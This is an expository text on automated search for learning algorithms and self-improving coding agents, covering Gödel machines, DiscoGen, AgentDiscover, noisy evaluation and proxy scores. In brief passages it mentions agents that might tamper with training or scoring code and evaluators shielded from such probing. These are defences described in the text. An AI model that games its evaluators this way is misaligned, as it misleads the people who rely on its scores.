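The LLM did well when the inputs were few and familiar. It failed badly on OPEN without memory, which has 20 inputs, and many of its programs crashed even though its prompt described every input. Formulas also failed there, because the number of possible formulas grows too quickly with the number of inputs. Copying a network into another of the same size required no extra simulation and sometimes improved results on new problems. For Learned Policy Gradient, both sizes of copy scored higher on average than the original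 in games outside its meta-training, though the results varied more.

When a good starting algorithm exists and the inputs are easy to understand, Goldie and colleagues recommend trying an LLM first. They couldn't find a suitable starting algorithm for Learned Policy Gradient, so they didn't test the LLM on it. For rules with many inputs, they recommend training a neural network despite the cost.

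The researchers meta-trained each method only once per case, so some of these rankings may be due to luck. The LLM's optimisers also had an advantage on new problems, because the researchers tuned a learning rate for them in each environment but not for the neural networks. On the other hand, o3-mini dates from early 2025, and a more recent LLM might do better with 20 inputs.

The LLM's success with the last version of OPEN also owed little to discovery. The LLM started from Adam, and its best program, written early on, was still very similar to Adam. When it tried to use more of the available inputs, the results got much worse. The trained network scored higher on the games used for meta-training but had adapted too closely to them. People had already tried Adam on a far wider range of problems than four small games, and a program close to Adam kept most of the benefit of that experience.

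## Scoring a system that improves the search itself

In the searches for learning algorithms, the searcher never got better at searching. The evolution strategies used to train VeLO worked the same way throughout meta-training, and o3-mini's parameters did not change while it wrote optimisers. People chose how each search would work, but they could also have had a computer try different search methods and keep the best.

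Improving the search system adds a third loop above the inner loop and the meta-loop. This loop changes how the system searches, for example by rewriting an LLM's instructions, giving an agent new tools, or changing the rule that picks which programs to build on.

To score a search system $M$, we give it a task $\tau$, let it search within a fixed budget and test the algorithm it returns, $M(\tau)$, on problems it hasn't seen. Its overall score is the average over tasks:

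$$V(M) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[S_{\text{test}}\big(M(\tau)\big)\right].$$

Computing each term in this average requires running a whole search. Suppose training one model takes 10 minutes, the evaluator tests each candidate algorithm on four datasets, and a search tries 50 candidates. One search then takes about 33 hours of computing. Scoring one search system on ten tasks takes about 333 hours, and comparing 30 search systems takes about 10,000. A meta-loop could test 15,000 learning algorithms in the same time.

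The other difficulty is giving credit to changes that help only later. An agent might start recording its failed attempts, which doesn't raise its score until a later version uses the record. A search that keeps only immediate improvements would discard this change.

### Proof or measurement

A search system that edits its own code needs a standard for deciding which edits to keep. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest one in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its goal and the known properties of its environment. The machine can rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after that part has proved that switching to the new code now will bring more expected reward than keeping the old code and continuing to search.

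The proof has to cover the possibility that further searching might find a better rewrite. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another one, at least if the machine's formal description is accurate. The machine also doesn't need to run the new code to find out whether it works, so it can credit a change for benefits that come later. If a change will help only after ten further changes, a proof can cover the whole sequence.

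These proofs are hard to find. Suppose a coding agent considers adding a tool that displays 50 lines of a file instead of the whole file. To prove that this will help, it would need a mathematical account of how its LLM will respond to each display on future tasks, and no such account exists. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some useful changes may have no proof. Schmidhuber's suggested method for finding proofs is related to Levin's universal search and, like it, has enormous constant factors in its running time.

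The alternative is to try the change and measure what happens. Eric Zelikman and colleagues did this in 2023 with the Self-Taught Optimizer. They began with a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts an LLM for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also code, so they ran it on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to other problems, so every score required a set of smaller searches.

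Each round changed the improver, the program that calls the LLM, but not the LLM itself. With GPT-4 as the LLM, the improvers got better over several rounds, and some used known search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. They also did better than the original on kinds of problem that weren't used to develop them. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell even though the loop was the same, so self-editing doesn't guarantee progress if the LLM's proposals aren't good enough.

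### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues applied the same standard to a complete coding agent. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent, which consists of a fixed LLM and Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, examines some of the tasks that agent failed, and has the agent edit its own Python code to address those failures. The system then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it still works. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, as are agents with few children.

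The researchers use a coding benchmark as a proxy for how good an agent is at improving agents. They reason that improving an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also edit itself better. The benchmark is much cheaper than running a new search for every agent, but one run of the system still took about two weeks and cost roughly 22,000 dollars.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent, though SWE-bench turned out to have serious faults of its own. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had added more precise editing tools and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them.

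Two controls tested where the gains came from. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so later agents never used their new abilities to make further changes. In the other, the system had no archive and always edited the latest agent. Both ended with lower scores than the full system. The first result suggests that better agents made better edits. The second is consistent with the problem of delayed credit, because some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents.

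### Judging an agent by its descendants

An archive keeps weak agents available but doesn't indicate which of them are worth developing. Wenyi Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, addressed this later in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They reported that an agent's own benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. They therefore estimate each agent's potential from the share of tests passed across its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants.

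Suppose two agents have each taken 20 tests and had two children, which have also taken 20 tests each.

| | Agent's own tests | Children's tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 15 of 40 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Agent B | 10 of 20 | 27 of 40 | 37 of 60 (62%) |

Agent A is the better coder, but changes to B have worked much better, so B has the higher clade score. The score includes the agent's own result because there is no other evidence about an agent without children. That result counts for less as descendants accumulate.

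The argument for this measure goes back to the original Gödel machine, which accepts a change based on all its later consequences. Wang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true long-term value of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Test results give only a rough estimate of that value. In their experiments, the method scored higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine on a sample of SWE-bench tasks with less than half the computing time. Part of the reduction came from testing agents on a few tasks at a time and devoting more computation to promising clades.

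Under a clade score, if B's child made the one useful change, B and B's parent and grandparent also get credit for it. The score can help decide where to search next, but it can't show which change caused the improvement.

### DiscoGen and its supply of tasks

An agent that improves itself on one benchmark may learn more about that benchmark than about coding or research. Goldie and colleagues raised this concern and built DiscoGen to supply enough different tasks to avoid the problem. Earlier collections contain between 7 and 75 similar research tasks, all written by hand. DiscoGen assembles tasks automatically from 14 areas of machine learning, including image classification, language modelling and predicting greenhouse gas levels.

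DiscoGen has all three loops. An agent's candidate algorithm trains models in the inner loop, and the agent revises that algorithm in the meta-loop. The third loop revises the agent, using the finished algorithm's results on meta-test problems.

In one sample task, the agent has to write two parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm, the loss function and the neural network design. The file for each starts out empty except for a description of its inputs and outputs. The optimiser, the training loop and the rest of the code are fixed. The network must have a form of memory. The meta-train problems are Ant (the simulated four-legged robot) and Freeway (a simplified Atari game). The agent can train on both as often as its budget allows and see the resulting scores.

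The meta-test problems are Pusher, in which a robot arm moves an object, and Craftax, a survival game. The agent isn't told about them, and DiscoGen doesn't create their files until the agent has finished. DiscoGen then keeps only the two files the agent was supposed to write and rebuilds everything else, so an agent that had tampered with the training loop or the scoring code would gain nothing from it at this stage.

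The number of possible tasks in each area follows from a few choices. Suppose an area has $m$ modules (parts of the algorithm that an agent might write), $d$ datasets and $b$ backends, which are alternative types of model. Each module is either fixed or open to change, and at least one must be open, which gives $2^m - 1$ combinations. Each dataset can be used for meta-training, used for meta-testing or left out, which gives $3^d$ arrangements. From these we subtract the $2^d$ with no meta-train dataset and the $2^d$ with no meta-test dataset. The arrangement that leaves out every dataset belongs to both groups, so we have subtracted it twice and must add it back once. There are also three possible goals (performance, speed or energy use) and two starting points (empty files or standard code). Altogether,

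$$N = 6 \cdot b \cdot (2^m - 1) \cdot (3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1).$$

With six modules, four datasets and two backends, there are 63 ways to choose the modules and 81 − 32 + 1 = 50 ways to arrange the datasets. This makes 6 × 2 × 63 × 50 = 37,800 tasks. A fifth dataset would raise the number of arrangements from 50 to 180 and the total to 136,080.

By this count DiscoGen has about 99 billion tasks, but that figure greatly overstates its variety. About 98 per cent of the tasks come from one area, reinforcement learning with several agents, because it has 17 environments to combine. Two tasks are nearly the same if they differ only in whether they include one particular environment. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing an area, with each equally likely, and then choosing a task within it. They also checked whether different tasks rank LLMs in the same order. The average correlation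 was about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, so the tasks overlap but aren't duplicates.

### What DiscoBench found

DiscoBench is a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks for testing agents. In each area, some tasks let the agent edit a single module and one lets it edit all of them. Goldie and colleagues gave an agent up to 24 hours per task, with up to 80 actions for single-module tasks and 100 for all-module tasks. They ran the agent with three openly available LLMs from 2025 and compared the results with those of the standard human-designed code.

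The agent often failed to produce anything that worked. Across all tasks, it succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts with GPT-OSS 120B and with Devstral 2, and in 66 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2. When it had to write every module, the success rates were 18 to 41 per cent. Many failures came from syntax errors or hard-coded data dimensions. In a separate test on a selection of quick tasks, the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 was 92 per cent when the agent started from standard code and 75 per cent when it started from empty files.

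To compare the algorithms' quality separately from these failures, the researchers repeated single-module tasks until each LLM had three working solutions. They left out a few tasks where this would have cost too much. The table gives Elo ratings, as in chess, based on which algorithm did better on each dataset.

| | Meta-train | Meta-test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard human-designed code | 1080 | 1153 |
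| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1049 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 986 | 954 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 885 | 894 |

On the meta-train problems, DeepSeek's algorithms trailed the standard code by 31 points, so the standard code would win about 54 per cent of comparisons. On the meta-test problems the gap was 155 points, and the standard code would win about 71 per cent. Someone who saw only the meta-train results would think the agent had nearly caught up with people. The gap also widened for the other two LLMs.

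Goldie and colleagues examined two algorithms that did especially well on new problems. One was a loss function for language models that rewards confident predictions in one term and discourages them in another. Neither algorithm had been the best on its meta-train problems, and the top performers there generally didn't transfer well. An agent that submits the candidate with the highest meta-train score may therefore discard its most useful discovery.

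### Tuning an agent's instructions

The researchers then used DiscoGen to improve the agent itself. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and a stronger LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the agent's instructions 30 times to try to raise the meta-test score. After each version, Claude received the scores of the agent's algorithms on the meta-train and meta-test problems. In one experiment, the agent worked on the same task all 30 times. In others, it worked on 5, 10 or 30 different tasks.

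Claude saw the meta-test scores, so at this level they were part of the training data. DiscoBench was the real test because the tuning had not used its tasks. Four of the 14 areas had also played no part in it.

| Tasks used for tuning | Familiar areas: meta-train | Familiar areas: meta-test | New areas: meta-train | New areas: meta-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
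| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

The meta-test ratings rise with every increase in the number of tasks, in both familiar and new areas, but the meta-train ratings do not rise consistently. Anyone choosing instructions by meta-train rating in the familiar areas would have picked the version tuned on 5 tasks, which scored 89 points lower on meta-test problems than the version tuned on 30.

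The instructions help explain the result. The version tuned on a single task was mostly about the game Breakout, one of that task's meta-train problems, and included suggestions for changes based on how much the Breakout scores varied. The 30-task version contained more general advice about research and machine learning. So a search system can overfit to its tasks, just as a learning algorithm can overfit to its datasets.

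The benefit in new areas was modest. The 30-task version led the one-task version by 41 points, which corresponds to winning about 56 per cent of comparisons, and the margins of error overlap. Claude also stayed the same throughout, so the better agent never helped write its own next set of instructions.

Third-level scores can take a lot of computing. Goldie and colleagues estimate that all the experiments and development for this work took 35,000 hours on high-end graphics chips, or about four years on one chip. Using the LLMs cost about $1,600. Even at a dollar per hour, the chips would have cost $35,000, more than 20 times as much.

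### The Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents can handle a research project from the first hypothesis to the written paper. Several workers explore different ideas at once and share their conclusions. For each idea, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist without running experiments, and another agent then writes and tests the code. A new program replaces the worker's current best only if it is correct and has a strictly higher score. The checklist does not affect this decision. This separates whether the agents tested the idea they meant to test from whether the program got better, two questions that a single score would mix up.

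In one project, the Agentic Scientist worked on the third level. It started from an evolution strategy controlled by a neural network, which had learned to use the scores from one batch of guesses to choose the next. It had to improve the program that trains such networks. To score one version of the program, an evaluator had to use it to train a new evolution strategy and then run that strategy on other problems.

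The evaluator normalised this score between the initial program and CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that people designed. If the initial program gets $x_0$ on a problem, CMA-ES gets $x_C$ and a new version gets $x$, a score of this kind is

$$\frac{x - x_0}{x_C - x_0}.$$

The result is 0 for the initial program and 1 for CMA-ES, which allows averaging across problems measured in different units. But the same improvement then counts for more on problems where the gap between these two methods is smaller. An improvement of 20 points raises the result by 2 where CMA-ES leads the initial program by 10 points, and by only 0.02 where it leads by 1,000. A version could therefore raise its average substantially through a small gain on one problem where the two methods were close.

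The final evolution strategy matched or beat CMA-ES, a strong standard method, on five of seven simulated robot tasks that were not used to develop it, and did worse on the other two. This is a good result for a learned method, but it measures the evolution strategy more than it measures The Agentic Scientist. To find out whether The Agentic Scientist is good at improving training programs in general, we would need to test it on many of them.

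### AgentDiscover and a test of advice

Most LLM-based search systems use a fixed rule, such as AlphaEvolve's islands, to choose which earlier programs the LLM sees. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to the agent. Every attempt goes into a database with its score, its parent programs and the ideas behind it, and the agent can search the database freely. When the agent gets stuck or its record of the session grows too long, it writes down a lesson and stops. A new agent then starts with the same database but without the old agent's reasoning.

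The researchers cite a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies, each given the same budget, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across problems and models. This fits the no-free-lunch theorems and is a reason to let the strategy vary with the problem.

AgentDiscover was compared with other systems that were given the same LLM and, where possible, the same amount of money. One task was to speed up a program for a simulated processor. AgentDiscover spent $25 and cut the program's running time to 1,016 processor cycles, while the best of four rivals spent $118 and reached 1,098. AgentDiscover also matched or beat every rival on 11 tasks in mathematics and computer systems. Each of these results comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to luck.

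An optional second agent, the meta-agent, works on the search itself. After each session it reads the notes the search agents wrote as they worked, compares them with the agents' scores, and writes advice for later agents. It can't see the evaluator or any of the candidate programs, so it can't study the scoring code for weaknesses, although it might pick up hints from the notes. Its instructions tell it to advise only on how to approach the problem and to let the search agents choose what to try next.

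To test whether the advice helped, Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran five searches on a scheduling task and copied each one at three points. Each copy then received one round of advice, and the original received none. This tests credit much more directly than a clade score does, because the two branches have the same history until the copy is made.

| After the split | With advice | Without advice |
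|---|---|---|
| Beat the previous best within 2 candidates | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Beat the previous best within 10 candidates | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Median score of all candidates | 0.832 | 0.801 |

After two more sessions, the advised branch's best score was better in ten of the 15 comparisons, the same in two and worse in three. If advice made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Even that figure makes the evidence for advice look stronger than it is, because the 15 comparisons came from only five searches and so were not independent.

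The meta-agent was also a stronger LLM than the search agent. It was Claude Opus 4.6 according to the main text and Claude Sonnet 5 according to an appendix, while the search agent was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The advice may have helped because a stronger model wrote it, rather than because reviewing past searches is useful. Comparing it with advice that the same model wrote before seeing any of the search would help separate these explanations.

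### Do the gains compound?

The most ambitious claim about these systems is that their gains will compound, because a better search system can find a still better one. Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Suppose the first improvement is worth 10 points on some scale, and every improvement leads to another that is $r$ times as large. If $r$ is less than 1, the total is

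$$10\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{10}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ the total is 20 points, and with $r = 0.8$ it is 50. In both cases, progress slows and stops unless something from outside, such as more computing power or a new human idea, restarts it. The process can keep going by itself only if $r$ is at least 1.

We can't work out $r$ from a rising benchmark score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents went from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, but the score rose too in the control, where the original agent made all the edits. The score also can't go above 100 per cent, so the curve might flatten because the agents have stopped improving or because the benchmark has run out of tasks they can solve.

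A better test would give the old and new versions of a search system the same third system to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results on unfamiliar tasks. It would need to count all the computing and human work, since a new version that does twice as well with ten times the resources isn't necessarily better at improving systems. It would also need to cover several generations, because the easiest improvements may come first. None of the experiments described here does all this. In the DiscoGen and AgentDiscover experiments, the LLM that gives advice doesn't change.

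There are also limits to how much a better searcher can speed up research. If a project spends half its time waiting for models to train, coming up with ideas instantly would at most double its speed. In the DiscoGen experiments, training models cost far more than using LLMs, so better ideas would save money mainly by reducing the number of experiments. Another limit is that most self-improving agents rewrite only the code around their LLM. When Lange and colleagues compared several LLMs in different agent software, the choice of LLM affected the quality of the resulting papers more than the choice of software. This is weak evidence because an LLM graded the papers, but it suggests that rewriting the software alone may soon bring diminishing returns.

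AI systems already contribute to the development of their successors in other ways. AlphaEvolve's speed-up of Gemini's training, for instance, produced a real saving, but one far too small to produce another of the same size by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger. In the calculation above, $r$ would be below 1 but rising. An estimate of $r$ could then go out of date quickly, and each new estimate would require many complete searches.

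## Scoring under noise and a limited budget

Counting the members of FunSearch's cap set gives 512 every time, but most scores are less stable. Two models trained with the same learning algorithm start from different random parameters and usually end with different scores. Training one model therefore gives only an estimate of how good the algorithm is.

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that improve other agents. It lists three sources of this randomness: the choice of test problems, the evaluator's marking, and the agent's behaviour on each attempt. The goal is to find the agent with the best average score over all three, using only a fixed number of evaluations.

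The same program can score very differently from one training run to the next. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite parts of standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They ran one of the resulting programs three times, each with a different seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices), to train a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and put it in place. The scores were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so a single run would have made the program look either useless or excellent.

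### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a search produces 1,000 equally good candidates, and the evaluator measures each one with a standard error of 1 point. The highest-scoring candidate will on average appear about 3.2 points better than it is, purely by luck. Running every candidate 16 times and averaging the results reduces the standard error to $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ points and the overestimate to about 0.8 points, but takes 16 times as much computation.

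A fresh test of the winner removes the exaggeration with far fewer runs. The winner's first score helped to select it, so that score probably includes good luck. A new score is as likely to be too low as too high. The average of sixteen new runs of the winner has a standard error of 0.25 points, and these runs add only 1.6 per cent to the original 1,000. Some of the bias will return if we include the first score in the new average, or if we retest ten finalists and report the best result.

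Real candidates differ in quality, which makes it harder to decide how often to test each one. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, one run has a standard error of 1 point, and we can do about 1,000 runs. The table shows the winner's average lead over a typical candidate.

| Candidates | Runs each | Apparent lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
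| 250 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 62 | 16 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Testing 62 candidates repeatedly finds a winner about as good as testing 1,000 candidates once each, and using four runs per candidate finds a slightly better one than either. With a noisier evaluator, more runs per candidate would help.

Li and colleagues retested their winning programs for this reason. The new score was lower than the one that had selected the program on seven of nine tasks, by up to 0.071 on a scale where good performance is about 1, and higher on the other two. The drop was probably small because the last round of selection had only five finalists. But the retests used the same three seeds as that round, so the new scores may still include some luck.

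Even three seeds can be too few. In MountainCar, a car must build up enough momentum to climb a hill. A successful run scores around −130, and a failed run scores exactly −200. One winning program averaged −178.6 over three seeds because two of the runs failed. Over ten seeds, it succeeded eight times and averaged −144.9. A program that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least twice in three runs.

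Repeated runs of the same search can also produce different scores. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compares search systems on the problem of renting cloud computers cheaply while meeting a deadline. It lists one score each for ShinkaEvolve (−88.6) and OpenEvolve (−95.1), where higher is better. A simpler system averaged −91.9 over 12 runs, with a margin of error of 2.75. If that margin is a 95 per cent confidence interval, two runs of the simpler system would typically differ by about 5 points. The 6.5-point gap between ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

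### Testing in stages

Repeated tests are practical only if each one is quick. *Janus* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) reports that a computer can verify a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications in less than a millisecond. Simulating five seconds of traffic in a large data-centre network takes 11 to 27 hours.

Giving every candidate a short test, and only the promising ones a full test, can reduce computing time. Suppose a full test takes 10 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics chip) and a search has 1,000 candidates. Fully testing them all takes 10,000 GPU-hours. Testing each for half a GPU-hour first takes 500, and fully testing the top tenth takes another 1,000, for a total of 1,500.

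The short test may eliminate the best candidate. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.7, the best candidate reaches the second stage about 90 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, it does so about 65 per cent of the time, and with 0.3, less than 40 per cent. Losing the best candidate matters less if the runner-up is nearly as good.

AlphaEvolve has an optional evaluation cascade of this kind. The user supplies sets of test cases of increasing difficulty, and a program moves to the next set only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. Novikov and colleagues also run new programs at a small scale first to catch faulty code. Catching faults is the safest use of a small test, since a program that crashes on a small input is faulty, but it is riskier to judge a working program this way.

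Li and colleagues used three stages. The table gives averages for one search on simulated robots that learn to move.

| Stage | Training steps | Seeds | Candidates | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 |
| Medium | 200,000 | 2 | about 18 | 21 |
| Full | 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 | 29 |

In each round, the candidate with the best short-test score moved to the medium stage, along with any others whose short-test scores beat that of the current medium-stage leader. The search took about 87 GPU-hours. Full tests of all 230 candidates would have taken an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours, or 15.3 times as many.

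That saving is an estimate because nobody ran all 230 full tests. It also doesn't show whether staged testing finds better algorithms than other uses of the same 87 hours. Li and colleagues tested this on four tasks with SAC, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Their complete method reached an average score of 0.784. A search that used only the short test reached 0.728, and one that gave every candidate the full test, and so could test only 13, reached 0.700. Both single-stage searches also lacked two other features of the complete method, so staging may not explain the whole difference. On both tasks with PPO, full tests alone did better than the complete method, and Li and colleagues claim an advantage for staging only with SAC.

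Some good algorithms learn slowly at first and overtake the others later. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their short test can discard these. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because slow starters do badly in it every time. Only a longer test, or one that measures something other than early performance, could identify them.

The search raised average scores on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The largest improvement, about 363-fold, was from a starting score of only 5, and the new program's three runs ranged from 240 to 4,459. When Li and colleagues started from stronger open-source versions of SAC on nine tasks, the median gain fell from about 40 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Although six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined spread between seeds, all nine were positive, which suggests a real but small improvement.

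### Lion, from small tasks to large ones

The optimiser Lion shows how staged testing can work for an algorithm intended for use at a much larger scale than is practical during the search. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Xiangning Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the search, which started from AdamW and changed its code at random. Each candidate trained a small model in about 20 minutes on one chip.

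Many programs that did well on these small tasks did not work on larger ones. Sometimes the best score in the search kept rising while performance on larger tasks fell. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on tasks about ten times as large. If a program beat the standard optimiser there, they tested it again on tasks about a hundred times as large. They also simplified the winning program by hand.

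Lion combines a running average of past slopes, $m$, with the current slope, $g$, and uses only the sign of the result. Leaving out a term that shrinks the parameters, its update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\text{sign}(0.9m + 0.1g), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99m + 0.01g.$$

If the combined slope is 0.002 for one parameter and −5 for another, both parameters move by $\eta$, in opposite directions. Lion uses less memory than Adam because Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter.

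Chen and colleagues reported that Lion could train some image models with as little as a fifth of the computing that the usual optimiser needed. Independent tests on language models were less favourable. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Jean Kaddour and colleagues reported that, with equal computing, Lion had no advantage over a standard optimiser whose learning rate fell to its final value by the end of training. In 2024, Rosie Zhao and colleagues compared several optimisers across a wide range of settings and found Lion and Adam about equally good. The larger tests had filtered out optimisers that worked only on small models, but they couldn't show that Lion would be better on every kind of model or against every well-tuned competitor.

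### Scores that help the search

A coarse score can give a search almost no guidance. Suppose a search for a program that plays a game scores each candidate by the number of matches it wins out of ten. A program that narrowly loses every match gets the same score as one that never gains a point.

Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends graded scores that reward partial success. For a game like this, it suggests

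$$\text{score} = \text{matches won} + w \times \frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{points possible}},$$

with $w$ less than 1. The fraction can't exceed 1, so points can break a tie but can't outweigh a win. The table shows what happens if $w$ is too large.

| Program | Matches won | Share of points | Score with $w = 0.5$ | Score with $w = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40% | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| B | 3 | 55% | 3.28 | 5.75 |
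| C | 4 | 30% | 4.15 | 5.50 |

With $w = 0.5$, C comes first, and B beats A on the tie-break. With $w = 5$, B comes first even though it won fewer matches than C. The search would then favor candidates that collect points at the expense of wins. Graded scores also have to be reliable. If the share of points depends mostly on luck, the search will build on B instead of A for no good reason.

Combining several measurements creates a similar problem with units. Suppose program A is 90 per cent accurate and takes 200 milliseconds, while program B is 50 per cent accurate and takes 199. If the score is accuracy as a fraction minus time in milliseconds, B wins because it is one millisecond faster. Google Cloud recommends dividing each measurement by the original program's value before combining them. If the original program was 80 per cent accurate and took 200 milliseconds, A now scores 0.125 and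 B scores −0.37.

Rescaling can also hide differences. On Li and colleagues' normalised scale, the MountainCar program that failed all ten times scored 0.908, and the one that succeeded eight times scored 0.937. Someone who saw only these scores would think both programs were good.

AlphaEvolve can also keep the measurements separate. It stores the best program on each measurement and the Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program beats on one measurement without being worse on another. However, Google Cloud suggests starting with a single score because it is easier to understand and debug.

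The LLM also reads the scores. Google Cloud warns that the LLM may miss the tenfold difference between 0.0000001 and 0.00000001, and suggests a scale such as 0 to 100. It also recommends showing the LLM the separate measurements so that it can reason about trade-offs.

For some tasks, nobody can write a reliable numerical score. In *Duel-Evolve*, Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose having the LLM compare candidates in pairs, since it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. The LLM's preferences replace the score, so errors in those preferences affect the search.

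### Ignoring the score

A graded score can lead a search in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot has to reach the exit of a maze and is scored by its final distance from the exit. If a dead end stops just short of the exit, robots that enter it will score well. The correct route may first lead away from the exit, so a robot that gets only partway along it will score worse. Researchers call such a problem deceptive.

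Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search for these problems. Their method favours robots that finish far from where earlier robots finished, and ignores the distance to the exit. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, another that finishes there scores poorly, while one that reaches a new corridor scores well. In a difficult maze from their 2011 paper, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while a search guided by distance found it in three.

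Novelty search worked partly because the maze was enclosed, which limited where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside, and novelty search nearly always failed. A space of programs has even more room for unhelpful novelty, because there are endless ways to write a program that does nothing useful.

People also have to decide what counts as different. The robot's final position was a sensible choice for a maze. For bin packing, we might compare the sizes of the gaps that each rule leaves, but not the variable names in its code. Although novelty search doesn't use the score to choose parents, it still needs a test to recognise success. AlphaEvolve's use of MAP-Elites is a compromise, since programs compete on their scores but only against similar programs.

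### Reusing old results

Scoring also takes less computation if the most demanding work is done once and reused. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes AutoTTS, a search for better ways to use computation when an LLM answers a question. An LLM can try several solutions to a maths problem at once, continue the promising ones and abandon the rest. A control algorithm decides when to do each.

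The researchers had the LLM write many solutions in advance and stored them. Each candidate control algorithm then chose which stored solutions to follow and how far, so the evaluator could score it without running the LLM again. The search cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes. In its economical setting, the resulting algorithm used about 70 per cent less text than generating 64 answers and taking a majority vote, with about the same accuracy. The algorithm also worked with a different LLM.

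Scoring all the candidates on the same stored solutions makes comparisons fairer, because no candidate gets a luckier set than the others. The winner may still be overfitted to those solutions, so it needs a test on new ones. The method also can't score a decision whose result nobody recorded, such as giving the LLM a hint halfway through a solution.

### Proxies written by an LLM

When stored results don't cover a candidate, a search can use a proxy, which is a quick program that predicts the result of the expensive test. The proxy may fail once the search moves beyond the examples used to build it. In Liu and colleagues' work on a fluorescent protein, the score from a fixed proxy rose to about 5.6 as the search it guided moved away from familiar versions of the protein, while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

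Their system, Janus, has an LLM write the proxies and keep revising them during the search. The LLM can draw on what it knows about the subject, such as that a computer network may work well until traffic exceeds its capacity, then suddenly start losing data. Liu and colleagues gave several types of proxy the same 12 simulations and asked them to predict the traffic level at which this would happen in eight unfamiliar networks. The LLM-written proxy was off by an average of 0.5 steps along the list of tested traffic levels, and the best conventional proxy by about 2.1.

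Janus then works as follows:

1. An LLM writes new candidate programs and, at intervals, new proxies.
2. Janus fits each proxy's adjustable numbers to the real test results so far.
3. It favours proxies that put the best known programs near the top of their rankings. A proxy that overestimates every program by 10 points can still do this perfectly.
4. The proxies help choose which candidates receive a real test, with some allowance for uncertainty and novelty.
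5. If a candidate does badly in the real test, the proxies that recommended it lose influence over similar candidates.

Only programs that pass a real test can become parents. A bad proxy can therefore waste tests or miss a good candidate, but it can't make a bad program the winner. On five scientific and engineering tasks, Janus achieved 99 per cent of the improvement that a similar search achieved without evolving proxies, and used 59.1 per cent fewer real tests on average. The 59.1 per cent figure excludes the work of writing and running the proxies, so Janus is most useful when real tests take a lot of time or resources.

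Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, searched for faster programs for solving a type of SAT problem. Testing every candidate on large problems would have taken too much computation, but a program that is fast with 100 variables may be far too slow with 1,000. They didn't know which measurements on small problems would predict success on large ones, so they used proxies written by LLMs.

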